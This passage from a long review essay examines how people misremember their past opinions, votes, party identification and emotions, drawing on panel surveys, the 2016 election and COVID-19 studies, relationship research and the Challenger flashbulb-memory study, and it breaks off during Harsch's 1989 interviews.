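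When asked the usual question, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support Cornish, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. But in the experiment, the accusation lowered Republicans' support by about 2 points on a seven-point scale and had almost no effect on Democrats, who presumably had little support to withdraw.

Across ten pieces of information and two parties, answers to the usual question gave the wrong direction for the effect in 12 of 20 cases, about as often as random guessing would. Many of the real effects were close to zero, so their direction was partly luck. When respondents could first say how much they supported the candidate or policy, the share who reported any change fell by about 10 percentage points, as we would expect if some of them had been using the change question to express their support.

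Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their current attitude and then what it would have been without the information. This method got the direction of the change wrong in only 3 of 20 cases. Some of the improvement may arise because the estimate reuses answers that also make up the experimental benchmark, but the improvement is large. Even with this method, people misjudged how much the information had changed their attitudes. Republicans reported about half of their real drop in support for Cornish, and Democrats reported a drop of half a point that the experiment didn't find. *Errata*, a list of corrections to the paper, notes that the drop Democrats reported was too large to attribute to chance.

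Surveys still often ask people whether an event changed their opinion. In *Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base?*, Barari, Coppock and colleagues (2024) found that Republicans said Donald Trump's indictment over classified documents had increased their support for him, while Democrats said it had decreased theirs.

These errors are the opposite of those in the spanking experiments, where people saw too little change. The wording probably explains much of the difference. A question about a particular scandal encourages people to take a side, unlike a request to circle the same number as last time. Wolfe and Williams mention a related puzzle. After reading arguments on both sides of a controversy, study participants often say their views have become more extreme, but their ratings before and after mostly don't show this.

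The statistician Thomas Lumley recommends asking people the same question over time instead of asking whether their opinion has changed. Lumley (2022) concedes that this can conflict with asking the best question, since a pollster who improves the wording can no longer compare the answers with earlier ones. Switching from telephone to online interviews causes a similar problem.

### From an hour's reading to a lifetime

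The spanking experiments give good evidence that changing someone's belief changes their memory of what they used to believe. The students who read opposing texts recalled initial ratings 1.1 points milder than those the other group recalled. The two groups' actual initial ratings, given weeks before they saw any text, had differed by only 0.17.

The implications for a person's values are less clear. Wolfe and Williams chose spanking partly because most of their students had no children and wouldn't be strongly committed to a view. A student can easily tick 2 out of 9, a strong answer, without caring much about the subject. Jarrett expects different results for deeply held beliefs, and that may well be right. A woman who argued about the Iraq war at every family dinner in 2003 has far more to remember than a student who once filled in a survey.

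On the other hand, the students had unusually good reason to suspect that they had changed. They had just read a one-sided text, and minutes later a researcher asked about their belief on the same subject. Someone who comes to prefer security to independence over twenty years may never get such a prompt. Her memories of the old value are probably stronger than the students' memories of their old beliefs, but she has less reason to look for a change. We can't learn from the experiments which of these differences matters more, because researchers can't randomly assign people to lose a value they have lived by. To study changes like that, they have to interview people, wait, and interview them again.

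## Surveys that check remembered opinions and votes against earlier interviews

In 1965, a team led by the political scientist M. Kent Jennings interviewed 1,669 seniors at 97 American high schools, along with one or both of each student's parents. Interviewers went back to both generations in 1973 and 1982, and to the former students again in 1997. The project was about how people acquire their politics, but it also left a record of what the participants had once said they believed.

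Gregory Markus, who worked on the panel, used that record in a 1986 article. In 1982 the parents and their grown children had placed themselves on scales for issues such as guaranteed jobs, aid to minorities, the rights of the accused, marijuana legalization and women's equality, and had marked where they thought they had stood in 1973. In both generations, the recalled positions followed the 1982 answers more closely than the actual 1973 answers. People more accurately recalled how liberal or conservative they had been overall.

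Markus's title distinguishes change that is observed, recalled and "explained". Observed change is C − P and recalled change is C − R. People explain a change by saying how they came to hold their present view, and they can only do that for the change they recall. A former student might have opposed guaranteed jobs in 1973 but support them in 1982 and think she always has. She may sincerely say that she got the idea from her parents. The quotation marks around "explained" seem fair, since she is explaining a history that didn't happen.

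### Remembering the 2016 candidates

*From Primary to Presidency* covers months instead of years. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In May 2016 they rated Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz from 0 (completely unfavorable) to 100 (completely favorable). Just before the November election, 414 of the original 602 rated the candidates again and then tried to reproduce their ratings from May. The averages for the two eventual nominees were:

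| Whom they rated, and who they were | May (P) | November (C) | Recalled (R) | Actual change | Perceived change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, by Democrats who had wanted her | 79.0 | 78.0 | 75.6 | −1.0 | 2.4 |
| Clinton, by Democrats who had wanted someone else | 42.1 | 50.6 | 46.9 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Trump, by Republicans who had wanted him | 83.9 | 77.0 | 80.3 | −6.9 | −3.3 |
| Trump, by Republicans who had wanted someone else | 38.3 | 38.5 | 42.7 | 0.2 | −4.3 |

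Democrats who had preferred another candidate, mostly Sanders, became 8.5 points more favorable toward Clinton and noticed a little over 40% of that change. Trump's early supporters became about 7 points less favorable toward him and noticed just under half of the change.

The last row doesn't fit. Republicans who had wanted another nominee felt no warmer toward Trump in November than in May, on average, but they remembered having been warmer in May than they were. The average hides people who moved in opposite directions, so it isn't much of a counterexample. But up to November it doesn't support the neat story in which partisans rally to a nominee and forget that they ever objected. After Trump won, the story fits better. In January these Republicans rated him at about 48 and recalled having given him about 46 in November, when the average had been about 38. (Some of the people behind the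 38 had dropped out by January, so the comparison is rough.)

Respondents were better at remembering which candidate they had wanted than how warmly they had felt. About 90% of Democrats correctly recalled whether they had wanted Clinton, and errors were equally common in both directions. Among Republicans, 25% of those who had wanted someone else recalled wanting Trump, while 13% of those who had wanted Trump recalled wanting someone else. There were only about 110 Republicans, so that difference could be due to chance.

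Using everyone's ratings, the researchers estimated how much the recalled rating depended on the May and November ratings. For Clinton, the weights were 0.36 for May and 0.54 for November. Between two voters who felt the same about him in November, one who had been 10 points warmer in May recalled being only 3.6 points warmer. The November rating had the larger weight for all four candidates.

### Could noisy ratings produce the same result?

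The November rating would get some weight even if everyone's memory were perfect, so these weights don't show that voters remembered less than half of what they used to feel.

Suppose that a quarter of the variation in ratings is noise, as Bartels estimated for the 1980 candidates, and that voters' real opinions in May and November correlate at 0.9. Suppose also that every voter remembers their real May opinion exactly. The same analysis would then give a weight of about 0.54 to the May rating and 0.31 to the November rating. The November rating gets some weight because it helps correct for the noise in the May rating. If nobody's real opinion had changed, the two weights would be equal, at about 0.43.

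Noise can therefore make the weights equal, but it can't make the November rating count for more, provided the two ratings are equally noisy and the noise in each is unrelated to the noise in the recollection. Voters in 2016 gave more weight to the November rating, so ordinary noise isn't enough to explain the result.

The second condition is the weak point because participants gave their current rating shortly before trying to recall the old one. Whatever led them to set the slider higher that day may have raised both answers. They may also have used the current rating as an anchor for the recalled one. Question order made no difference in Wolfe and Williams's later research on beliefs, which is somewhat reassuring, but nobody varied the order here.

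The more confident people were that they had recalled their May ratings correctly, the more closely those recollections matched their current ratings, so confidence was not a sign of accuracy. In January, the researchers explained to participants how current attitudes can bias memory and asked whether this might have happened to them. Only 24% of the 326 who replied said it might have. The figure would probably have been higher if participants had been pressed, because replies that didn't mention memory were counted as denials. Those who acknowledged possible bias showed less of it in their recollections of May, but not of November.

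### The pandemic, remembered by the vaccinated and the unvaccinated

Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues (2023), in *Historical narratives about the COVID-19 pandemic are motivationally biased*, found that groups with the same past and present views made different errors when recalling their past views, which would not happen if people simply copied their present view into the past. Their four studies, published in *Nature*, included 10,776 people in 11 countries.

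In one study, 1,644 Germans who had answered a survey in 2020 or early 2021 answered it again in late 2022 and tried to recall their old answers. To help them, the researchers described the state of the pandemic at the time of the first survey and showed a chart of cases. Vaccinated people recalled rating their probability of infection at 4.30 on a seven-point scale, but they had rated it at 3.68. The overestimate was larger among those who identified strongly with being vaccinated, for example by saying they were proud of it. Among the unvaccinated, people who identified strongly with *not* being vaccinated recalled lower probabilities.

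Among 3,105 Germans and Austrians who recalled their attitudes and behavior in December 2021, the vaccinated and unvaccinated also made different errors. The vaccinated overestimated how risky they had thought the virus was and how much they had avoided other people. The unvaccinated underestimated how much they had trusted the government and scientists. The two groups' errors about wearing masks did not clearly differ.

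Sprengholz and colleagues conclude that motives and identity distort memories in these directions. A vaccinated person may like to think that she was right to worry, and an unvaccinated person that he was never fooled. People who recalled more worry and trust than they had originally reported also tended to judge the government's measures more favorably, although the correlations were modest, from 0.24 to 0.36.

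However, an implicit theory of the kind Ross described could produce the same errors without any motive. If a vaccinated woman assumes that her worry has faded since her injection, she will recall having been more worried than she was. An unvaccinated man who thinks he always knew the danger was exaggerated will assume no such change. Strong identification with one's choice might affect these assumptions, so the results for identification don't rule out this explanation.

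### Paying people to remember correctly

If people misremember because the wrong answer is more flattering, a large enough reward for accuracy should reduce the error at least somewhat. Sprengholz and colleagues tested this in the German and Austrian study by telling some participants that accurate answers would improve their chances in a raffle for 100 euros. This made no significant difference, but with roughly a thousand people in the group, the raffle was worth only about ten cents per person on average.

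Another group received information about errors in recall, which did not significantly help either. But participants guessed how many of 100 other people had underestimated their earlier answers, then received a random figure between 10% and 90%, so many of them had no reason to conclude that memory is biased toward the present, or that theirs was. The researchers detected no effect from either intervention, but their tests could not establish that the effects were practically zero.

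A larger prize worked better. In July 2023, half of 906 vaccinated Germans were told that they could each win 25 euros, with a better chance the closer their recollection was to their 2021 answer. Without the prize, people overestimated their earlier rating of their probability of infection by about 1.6 points, after adjusting for their past and present ratings. The prize reduced this error by about 0.4 points. Across six questions, it also slightly increased the weight of the old answer in people's recollections, by 0.08.

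As a check, everyone also recalled what time of day they had taken the 2021 survey, which nobody has a reason to distort. The prize had no significant effect on these answers, and Sprengholz and colleagues take this as evidence that motives lie behind the other errors. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the estimated increase in weight on the true time of day was 0.09, about the same as the 0.08 for the pandemic questions. The time-of-day estimate was not significant, but it came from a single question, while the pandemic estimate came from 5,360 answers.

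Although the research covered 11 countries, the researchers compared people's recollections with their own earlier answers only in Germany and Austria. For the other study, they recruited 5,121 new people in ten countries, including Japan, Mexico and the United States, and asked them to estimate how other people had felt in early 2020. Most people in every country overestimated how many had thought infection likely, and in eight of the ten countries, most underestimated how many had thought it would be severe. Someone could make either mistake because of news they had read since, without misremembering how they themselves had felt.

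### Recalling one's party

It is easier to judge whether someone remembers calling himself a Democrat in 1972 than whether he remembers a rating of 3.68. Niemi, Katz and Newman (1979), in *Reconstructing Past Partisanship*, tested people's recall of their party identification, meaning the party they thought of themselves as belonging to, in four American panels. Two came from the national election studies, including the 1972–76 panel mentioned earlier. The other two were the parents and the former students of the Jennings project.

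They sorted people into Democrats, independents and Republicans. They also gave people the benefit of the doubt, counting a recollection as correct whenever the questions left its meaning unclear. The results were:

| Panel | Wrong about their old party, at least | Changed party identification | Changers who reported no change | Non-changers who reported no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, 1956–60 | 18.8% | 22.9% | 93.2% | 97.7% |
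| Parents, 1965–73 | 19.9% | 23.4% | 91.8% | 95.5% |
| Adults, 1972–76 | 18.9% | 25.8% | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| Former students, 1965–73 | 29.4% | 42.2% | 67.4% | 83.7% |

The error rates in the first column are minimums. Niemi and colleagues thought the real rate for 1972–76 was more like 25% to 30%, because many independents gave answers too vague to be proved wrong.

The former students noticed more of their changes than the other groups did, but they also reported more changes that hadn't taken place. Young adults probably expect to have changed since high school, which would explain both results. On balance, their answers contained more information, though not a lot. If a former student said she hadn't changed, the probability of a change fell from 42% to 37%. For an adult in the 1972–76 panel, the same answer lowered it from 26% to 25%.

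People's memories were also inconsistent. Members of the 1972–76 panel described their past party identification in three different years, and more than half gave conflicting accounts. Of those who said in 1972 that they had ever changed their identification, 91% contradicted that account within the next four years. Some of these conflicts were only about the year of the change, but a quarter of the whole panel gave conflicting answers about whether they had ever changed.

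Some of the apparent errors may come from the questions. Interviewers asked Democrats, for instance, whether there was ever a time when they had thought of themselves as Republicans or independents, and if so when they had changed. They didn't ask people what they had said in 1972. A loyal Democrat who was fed up in the fall of 1972 and told an interviewer he was an independent might not count that as such a time, so he would appear to have changed without noticing.

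Switches from one party to the other are harder to explain away. In the 1972–76 panel, 36 people switched, and 89% of them reported no change of any kind. Some of these switches could be clerical errors. Nearly 700 people named one of the two parties in both years, so if interviewers recorded the wrong party one time in a hundred, they would have created about 14 false switches, and those people would have been right to report no change. That would still leave about 22 real switches, but only about four of the 36 people reported any change.

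### Recalling one's vote

In three German panels between 1998 and 2008, at least a third of the people interviewed again couldn't say which party they had voted for about three years earlier, or named the wrong one, even though a vote is an act on a particular day and so should be easier to remember than a loyalty. Error rates were lower in earlier panels in Britain, the Netherlands and Norway.

In Germany, changing parties affected how accurately people recalled their past votes far more than age or education, which made almost no difference. Between 1998 and 2002, people who had since switched to another party were more than 40 percentage points less likely to recall their old vote correctly than people who hadn't, even if they had originally given both votes to one party. Many people evidently answer with the party they prefer now. Counting switches from the recollections of voters interviewed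 only once will therefore make the electorate look more loyal than it is.

Germans have two votes, one for a local candidate and one for a party, and they can split them between parties. Almost two-thirds of the people who had split their votes gave a wrong answer about their party vote, compared with at most three in ten of those who had given both votes to the same party. More than half of the people who had split their votes in 2005 later said that they hadn't.

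None of these panels had access to people's ballots, so P is what people told an interviewer around the time of the election. If some of them misreported their vote then, a correct recollection later would be counted as an error.

### Embarrassment and forgotten abstentions

A man who voted for a party he now despises may remember doing so but prefer not to admit it. To an interviewer, this looks the same as a faulty memory, because in both cases he names the party he supports today.

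The German vote-splitters help to distinguish faulty memory from concealment. Few people would be ashamed of having split their votes, but even among voters who hadn't changed parties since, those who had split their votes were 11 to 25 percentage points less likely to answer correctly. They probably had more to remember and mixed it up. In the pandemic studies, a participant who remembered his old answer and was hiding it could have collected 25 euros by telling the truth, but most of the error remained despite that offer. The error that disappeared might have come from concealment or carelessness.

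Embarrassment about backing a loser should also affect recall differently from reconstruction. Suppose a woman voted for the winner, then moved to the losing party. She will recall voting for the loser if she works backward from her present view, but she will report her vote correctly if she wants to have been on the winning side. Researchers need to look at such people separately to tell which tendency is stronger, because both tendencies produce the same mistake among people who voted for the loser and then moved toward the winner.

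Smith (1982), in *Discrepancies in Past Presidential Vote*, notes that earlier American research consistently found too many people claiming to have voted and too many claiming to have voted for the winner. The first discrepancy can cause the second. Suppose that, of 100 adults, 32 voted for the winner, 28 voted for the loser and 40 did not vote. If ten of the nonvoters later say they voted, eight of them for the winner, the winner's share rises from 53% of actual voters to 57% of claimed ones, even though everyone who voted has remembered correctly.

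American election offices record who voted, though not for whom, so researchers can check whether people who say they voted actually did. They can't tell from the record why a claim is false. Some people who stayed home say they voted because they are ashamed that they didn't, but someone who votes in most elections could reasonably assume that she voted in this one too, just as people fill in an old attitude from their present one. Asking soon after the election should reduce such memory errors more than it reduces false claims made out of shame.

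### Weighting polls by recalled vote

These errors create a practical problem for pollsters. People who agree to answer a poll don't perfectly represent the public, so pollsters count some answers more than others, which is called weighting. One method is to ask people how they voted last time and weight the answers so that the recalled votes match the actual result.

Suppose party A beat party B by 52% to 48%. A pollster then interviews 1,000 of those voters, and her sample happens to match the result exactly, with 520 A voters and 480 B voters. But 48 of the B voters have since switched to A and recall voting for it. So 568 people say they voted for A, and 432 say they voted for B. The pollster concludes that A's voters were more likely to answer, and she counts each of the 568 as 0.92 of a person and each of the 432 as 1.11.

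Suppose also that 90% of A's original voters still support A, as do 5% of those who correctly recall voting for B. True support for A among the 1,000 is then 54%. Although the sample was accurate, weighting lowers the estimate to just under 50% and removes A's lead.

If the sample had really contained 568 of A's voters, the same weights would have been correct. A pollster with a single survey can't distinguish the two cases, because the recalled votes are the same in both. After Germany's 2005 election, the large parties received more recalled votes than actual ones, while small parties tended to receive fewer. Pollsters who weighted by those recollections would have given too much weight to people who remembered voting for a small party.

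In the 2024 American presidential election, many pollsters weighted by how people recalled voting in 2020, but the *New York Times*/Siena College poll, one of the best known, did not. If people over-remember voting for the winner, this weighting shifts a poll toward Trump, because Joe Biden won in 2020. Polls in 2024 generally understated Trump's support, so the shift was in the right direction. But it would have reduced the error just as well if the polls had missed Trump's supporters for some unrelated reason, so this doesn't show that people had remembered their votes accurately.

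Pollsters who keep a standing panel can avoid most of the problem of misremembered votes by asking members within days of an election how they voted, then using that answer for years afterward instead of asking them to recall their vote. They still have to worry about who leaves the panel.

### What panels add, and where they are weak

In the spanking experiments, the researchers picked the topic, caused the change and asked about it within the hour. Panel surveys track changes that people made on their own, on matters some of them cared about, such as their party or whether to be vaccinated. Only panels can estimate how often such changes happen and how many people notice them. For example, they showed that about nine in ten American adults who changed their party identification denied it.

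In exchange, researchers give up the random assignment that would show whether the change caused the errors.

The most serious doubt is how much real change there was for people to notice. Zaller and Feldman (1992) report that almost all of the instability in people's answers appears to be random, based on panels with three or five interviews, which can separate lasting change from noise. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* reached a similar conclusion from 183 questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that repeatedly interviewed panels of people between 2006 and 2014. It found that most changes in attitudes and behavior were either short-lived or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on high-profile issues.

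If that is right, many people who tell a researcher "I haven't changed" are correct, and their recorded answers are misleading. This would apply to much of what Markus found on the issue questions, since he compared only two interviews. It applies less to the questions people find easiest to answer consistently. Lowenthal and Loewenstein mention that the political scientist Philip Converse found "symbolic" attitudes much more stable than the rest. Random errors also can't explain why vaccinated and unvaccinated people misremembered in different directions, because such errors would not depend on who was vaccinated.

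Dropout probably makes people's memories look more accurate than they are. Only 935 of the 1,669 high school seniors in the Jennings study, or 56%, took part in all four rounds, and 55% of participants in the 2016 study stayed to the end. People who find politics dull seem most likely to leave a political survey. In the 1972–76 panel, those who followed public affairs most of the time had a minimum error rate of 14%, compared with 18.9% for everyone, so a panel that loses its less interested members should make fewer mistakes than the public. The gap is too small for dropout to have changed the overall findings.

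Repeated interviews could also improve memory, since people who have struggled to recall an old answer might pay more attention to the next one. The 2016 study offers a partial test. By January 2017, its participants had already done the exercise once, and they had to think back only about two months instead of six. The standardized weights on their past and current ratings were 0.38 and 0.59, nearly the same as in November (0.37 and 0.58).

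## Remembered emotions and feelings toward partners

People misremember their feelings as well as their opinions. The psychologist Linda Levine's explanation starts from appraisal theories, a common account of emotion in which people feel an emotion when they judge that an event helps or harms their goals. Psychologists call this judgment an appraisal. Someone who thinks an event has blocked a goal will tend to feel angry, and someone who can't tell how an event will turn out will tend to feel afraid.

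Levine, Schmidt and colleagues (2012), in *Remembering the Silver Lining*, apply this theory to memory. As a woman's memory of an emotion fades, she relies more on how she now judges the event to work out how she must have felt. If her judgment has changed, the emotion she remembers tends to fit the new judgment better than the old one.

The appraisal account is similar to Ross's theory about remembered attitudes, but the remembered emotion doesn't have to resemble the present one. A student who failed an exam last week is no longer nervous about it, but he may still conclude that he must have been terrified, because the exam now looks like a disaster.

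### Ross Perot's supporters

In July 1992 Ross Perot, a Texas billionaire running for president as an independent, abruptly withdrew from the race. He reentered it in the fall and lost. After the withdrawal, *Reconstructing memory for emotions* (Levine, 1997) asked 227 of Perot's supporters to rate their emotional reactions to it. After the November election, 147 of them recalled those reactions and described their current views of him. Some had stayed loyal, some had left and come back, and others had deserted him.

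The supporters' memories depended on what they thought of Perot in November, as Levine, Murphy and colleagues (2021) explain in *Remembering Facts versus Feelings in the Wake of Political Events*. Those who viewed him favorably remembered being more hopeful and less angry in July than they had reported. Those who had turned against him underestimated how hopeful they had been, but not how angry.

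This makes sense if the supporters were judging the withdrawal again. Those who still liked Perot in November may have seen it as a brief interruption that wasn't worth much anger, while those who had given up on him may have seen it as a betrayal and their earlier hope as foolish. A general habit of exaggerating past emotions can't explain these results, and Levine found no such habit. However, about a third of the supporters dropped out of the study before November, and those who had lost interest in Perot were probably the least likely to reply.

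*Remembering past emotions* examined reactions to the acquittal of the former football star O. J. Simpson. Participants described their reactions a week after the verdict and recalled them two months later. The more they had changed their minds about Simpson's guilt, the less stable their memories of happiness and anger were.

### Exam nerves

Safer, Levine and Drapalski (2002) tested the account by examining whether learning a grade affected students' memory of exam anxiety. College students rated their anxiety immediately before a midterm exam and recalled it a week later, either before learning their grades or immediately afterward. Compared with students who didn't yet know their grades, those who learned that they had done well underestimated how anxious they had been, and those who learned that they had done poorly overestimated it.

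*Memory bias in the recall of pre-exam anxiety* found the opposite. Students rated their anxiety 48 hours before an exam and recalled it after getting their results. Those who had beaten their target grade overestimated their earlier anxiety, while those who had missed their target underestimated it. The study attributes this to a wish to think well of oneself. Doing well is more impressive for a student who was very anxious, and a student who did badly may prefer not to remember her anxiety.

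Regression to the mean could also have affected the students' recall, if those who were unusually calm two days before the exam were more likely to beat their targets and later remembered their usual level of nerves. This would work against the pattern that Safer and his colleagues found, which makes their result harder to dismiss.

Still, the conflict exposes a weakness in the appraisal account. A good grade can lead a student to think that the exam was never much of a threat, which suggests she was calm, or that she overcame her fear, which suggests she was anxious. Unless researchers measure what people now think of the event, they can make the account fit either result.

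In a 2012 study, Levine and colleagues followed 264 Italian students facing their high school exit exam. Three weeks before the exam, the students rated their emotions and how much they were using various ways of coping, such as trying to see the positive aspects of the experience. About three weeks after the exam, they recalled their earlier emotions. The more they had tried to see the positive aspects, the more they overestimated their positive feelings and underestimated their negative ones. Their appraisals, which had become more favorable since before the exam, accounted for part of this association.

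Distracting oneself and suppressing one's feelings showed no such association. For distraction this means little, because students' answers to the two questions that measured it barely agreed. The students chose how to cope, so the study can't show that looking for a silver lining caused the errors. Cheerful people may tend both to look for a silver lining and to make these errors.

### Couples who remember growing closer

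In a study Cathy McFarland and Michael Ross published in 1987, students rated the people they were dating, then two months later rated them again and tried to recall their original ratings. Students whose opinion of their partner had improved remembered their first rating as higher than it was, and those whose opinion had worsened remembered it as lower. As in the political panels, noise probably explains some of this.

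Over several years, couples tend to make a different error and remember improvement that didn't happen. In a study published in 1999, the sociologist Susan Sprecher surveyed dating couples repeatedly. In each round, people who were still together said their love, commitment and satisfaction had grown since the last, but their scores on the scales they filled in each time generally hadn't risen.

Their reports of change were still informative. People who reported more growth tended to have scores that had improved, and their relationships were more likely to last. Those whose relationships ended reported that their feelings had declined in the months before. So a couple's claim to have grown closer is weak evidence that they have, though couples who claim more growth than others have probably done better.

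Karney and Coombs (2000), in *Memory Bias in Long-Term Close Relationships*, used 20 years of data from a sample of wives. The wives' ratings of their marriages declined over the first ten years and again over the next ten. But at the ten-year point, they remembered the past as worse than they had rated it at the time, so the present seemed like a significant improvement.

Suppose a wife once rated her marriage at 8 out of 10, now rates it at 7, and recalls having said 6. Her actual change is −1, but her perceived change is +1. The share of change noticed is −1, so she sees a change of the right size in the wrong direction. Bias toward the present alone would put her recalled rating between 7 and 8. To explain a 6, we need something like an implicit theory that marriages get better with time.

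At 20 years, the wives still remembered the past as worse than they had rated it, but their recollections now resembled their current ratings. They seem to have gone from believing their marriages had improved to believing they had stayed the same, while their ratings kept falling. Karney and Coombs found that the bias at 10 years predicted how the wives' satisfaction changed over the following decade. They suggest that misremembering the past may help people stay satisfied with a long relationship.

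The objection to the study-skills experiment applies here too, since experience may have changed how the wives used the scale. A newlywed may rate her marriage an 8 because she doesn't yet know how good or bad a marriage can be.

A study of newlyweds that Benjamin Karney presented at a conference partly answers this objection. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Convention Coverage*, he and his colleagues asked couples every six months, for two and a half years, how their relationship had recently changed. The couples reported stability or decline at almost every interval, but at the end they recalled improvement after every interval. A change in how they used a rating scale can't easily explain why they remembered improvement after reporting decline.

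Present feelings also affect how people remember a relationship, alongside the belief that it has improved. Ellwood (2022), in *Your current feelings about your relationship influence the way you remember it*, describes research in which people were too negative about their relationship's past. Those who felt good about the relationship now showed less of this bias and were more optimistic about its future.

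### How accurate are remembered emotions?

Other evidence suggests that people remember the intensity of their emotions fairly well. In a 2021 paper by Levine and colleagues, 571 Americans rated how happy, angry and scared they felt about Donald Trump's 2016 victory about two days after the election. Almost six months later, they tried to recall those ratings. The researchers subtracted the average of anger and fear from happiness to get a score between −8 and 8, then measured how far the recalled score was from the original. On average, the recollections were about 91% accurate.

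Because the scale spans 16 points, 91% accuracy means a typical error of about 1.5 points. Someone who remembered nothing and simply gave their current feelings would have done almost as well, because most people's feelings hadn't changed much. Given the published spread of the changes, this strategy would have been about 87% accurate if the changes roughly followed a bell curve, and at least 83% accurate whatever their distribution.

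Averages can also make memory look more accurate than it is. *Overestimating the intensity of negative feelings in autobiographical memory* (Castillo, Fan and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of people who rated their grief six months after their spouse died and recalled it four and a half years later. The recalled grief was only 2.1% less intense on average than the original ratings, yet people's current grief was a better predictor of what they recalled than their original grief was. Suppose two widows both rated their grief at 6. One has recovered well and recalls a 5, while the other is still struggling and recalls a 7. Their errors cancel out, so the average recalled rating is still 6.

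Castillo and colleagues review another study with a similar result, on how people remembered their feelings about Brexit, the United Kingdom's vote to leave the European Union. In that study, 46.9% of participants overestimated their earlier negative feelings and 42.7% underestimated them, so there was no detectable error on average.

Whether people overestimate or underestimate a past feeling also depends on which feeling they recall. Kaplan, Levine and colleagues (2016), in *Forgetting Feelings*, asked people shortly after the 2008 and 2012 American elections how they felt about the result and how they felt in general. A month later, people underestimated their emotion about the result because the election had come to seem less important. But they overestimated the intensity of their general mood, because their strong reaction to the result influenced their memory of how they had felt in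 general.

| Feeling recalled | Time between report and recall | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Anger about the 2016 result | About 6 months | 0.28 points too high (scale of 1 to 9) |
| Happiness about the 2016 result | About 6 months | 0.17 points too low |
| Fear about the 2016 result | About 6 months | 0.30 points too low |
| Emotion about the 2008 and 2012 results | 1 month | Too low |
| General mood after those elections | 1 month | Too high |
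| Grief for a spouse | 4.5 years | 2.1% too low, not statistically significant |
| Stress during the COVID-19 pandemic | About 13 months | Too high |

Castillo and colleagues based the pandemic figure on 726 people they surveyed twice, and found the same tendency in memories of feelings after the September 11 attacks. People whose well-being had improved more during the pandemic overestimated their past stress less. But 60% of the original participants didn't return for the second survey, so the result may not apply to everyone.

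Levine and colleagues suggest that people exaggerate past anger because they forget the details of a political event but remember that it thwarted their goals. Fear depends on uncertainty, which disappears once people know what happened. The researchers found the same errors when 733 people recalled their feelings about Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion. Participants overestimated their anger and underestimated their fear and happiness. However, 91% of them supported the winning side, so they were presumably close to the bottom of the scale for anger and the top for happiness, which left more room for errors in those directions. This doesn't explain why people underestimated their fear, since many of the winners can't have been very afraid.

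A good memory for facts doesn't seem to help people remember their past feelings. The 2016 study included 33 people with highly superior autobiographical memory, a rare ability to remember personal and public events in great detail, even from decades ago. They answered 62% of factual questions about the campaign correctly, compared with 51% for everyone else, but were no better at recalling their own feelings. With only 33 people in this group, the study could have missed a small advantage.

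Levine, Lench and colleagues (2020) found in *Predicted and Remembered Emotion* that people remembered their emotional reactions to Trump's victory more accurately than they had predicted them three weeks before the election. Yet they were more confident in their predictions, apparently because the future felt more important and they imagined it more vividly.

### Remembered feelings as evidence of past values

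People often use a remembered feeling as evidence of what they once cared about. If appraisal theories are right, an emotion is good evidence of a person's goals at the time. If a woman wrote in her diary in 2003 that she was furious about the invasion of Iraq, that suggests she cared about something she thought the invasion threatened.

A woman who opposes a war may tell a friend that she always opposed it and can even remember how angry she was. The anger seems to confirm the opinion, but she may have reconstructed both from her current view of the war without realizing it. That possibility makes her memory of the anger weaker evidence of what she once thought, and if she did reconstruct both, the anger is not separate evidence at all.

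The review *Sources of Bias in Memory for Emotions* describes remembered emotions as condensed summaries of how past experiences bear on current goals. Such summaries can be useful. For example, a man deciding whether to return to a political party may be better off remembering its conduct as he sees it now than as he felt about it at the time. But if his memories change to suit his current goals, he can't rely on them to find out whether those goals have changed.

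Memory may work better for the things people care about most. In the 2016 study, those who considered the election more important remembered their feelings about it more accurately. But accuracy was worse among people for whom its importance had changed, and people whose values have changed will often find that different events matter to them. Memory was most reliable, with little bias, among people whose feelings about the result had stayed the same and who therefore had the least change to notice.

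## Confident but wrong memories of major events

Some memories are so vivid that they seem beyond doubt. In 1977 the psychologists Roger Brown and James Kulik proposed that surprising and important news sets off a special mechanism in the brain, which records the moment in lasting detail. They called a vivid memory of learning about a shocking public event a flashbulb memory. In their best-known example, the assassination of President Kennedy in 1963, one man recalled holding a carton of Viceroy cigarettes when he heard the news. Because they saw no use in remembering this detail, Brown and Kulik took it as a sign that the brain had copied everything the man was paying attention to.

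Brown and Kulik had no record from 1963 to compare with the memories. According to Harsch (2010), in *Flashbulb Memories as Narrative Tales*, they counted a memory as a flashbulb memory if the person said they remembered hearing the news and could give at least one detail of the circumstances. Day and Ross (2014), in *Predicting confidence in flashbulb memories*, suggest that Brown and Kulik believed these memories were accurate partly because they were so sure of their own. Craik and Jacob, in *What Are Flashbulb Memories?*, describe an 1899 study in which people confidently gave small details of how they had heard about Abraham Lincoln's assassination 33 years earlier.

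### The Challenger explosion

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. About 23 hours later, 106 psychology students at Emory University filled in a questionnaire about how they had heard the news. In the fall of 1988, Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch asked the 44 who were still at Emory to describe again how they had heard. Only 11 of them remembered filling in the first questionnaire.

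One student, whom Neisser and Harsch call RT, wrote in 1988 that she had been watching television with her roommate when a news flash came on. She rated her confidence 5 out of 5, the highest rating, for where she was, what she was doing, who was with her and how she heard the news. In her first account, quoted in *Phantom flashbulbs* (1992), she had been in a religion class when some people walked in and started talking about the explosion, and she watched the coverage in her room after class.

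Neisser and Harsch scored each student's later account against the first one. They scored place, activity and source of the news separately, giving 2 points for a match, 1 for a near miss and 0 for a different answer. They gave one more point to students who were mostly right about the time of day and who else was present, for a maximum of 7. RT's two accounts disagree about place, activity, source and who else was present, so she would score 0.

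The average score was 2.95. Three students scored 7 and four scored 6, while 15 of the 44 scored 0 or 1. The scoring was fairly lenient, since a student who named the wrong friend as the source still got a point. Yet the students' average confidence was 4.17 out of 5.

Neisser and Harsch suspected that many of the wrong memories were real memories of a later moment. In the first questionnaire, 21% of the students said they had learned of the explosion from television, but 45% said so in 1988. RT had watched the news in her room that day and may have come to remember this as the moment she found out.

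### Students' reactions to their own first accounts

Harsch interviewed 40 of the students in the spring of 1989 and tried to help them recover their original memories. She asked them to go through the event backward, to recall the rest of that day and to imagine other ways they might have heard the news. She then asked a question that hinted at the original answer. Finally, she showed them what they had written in 1986.

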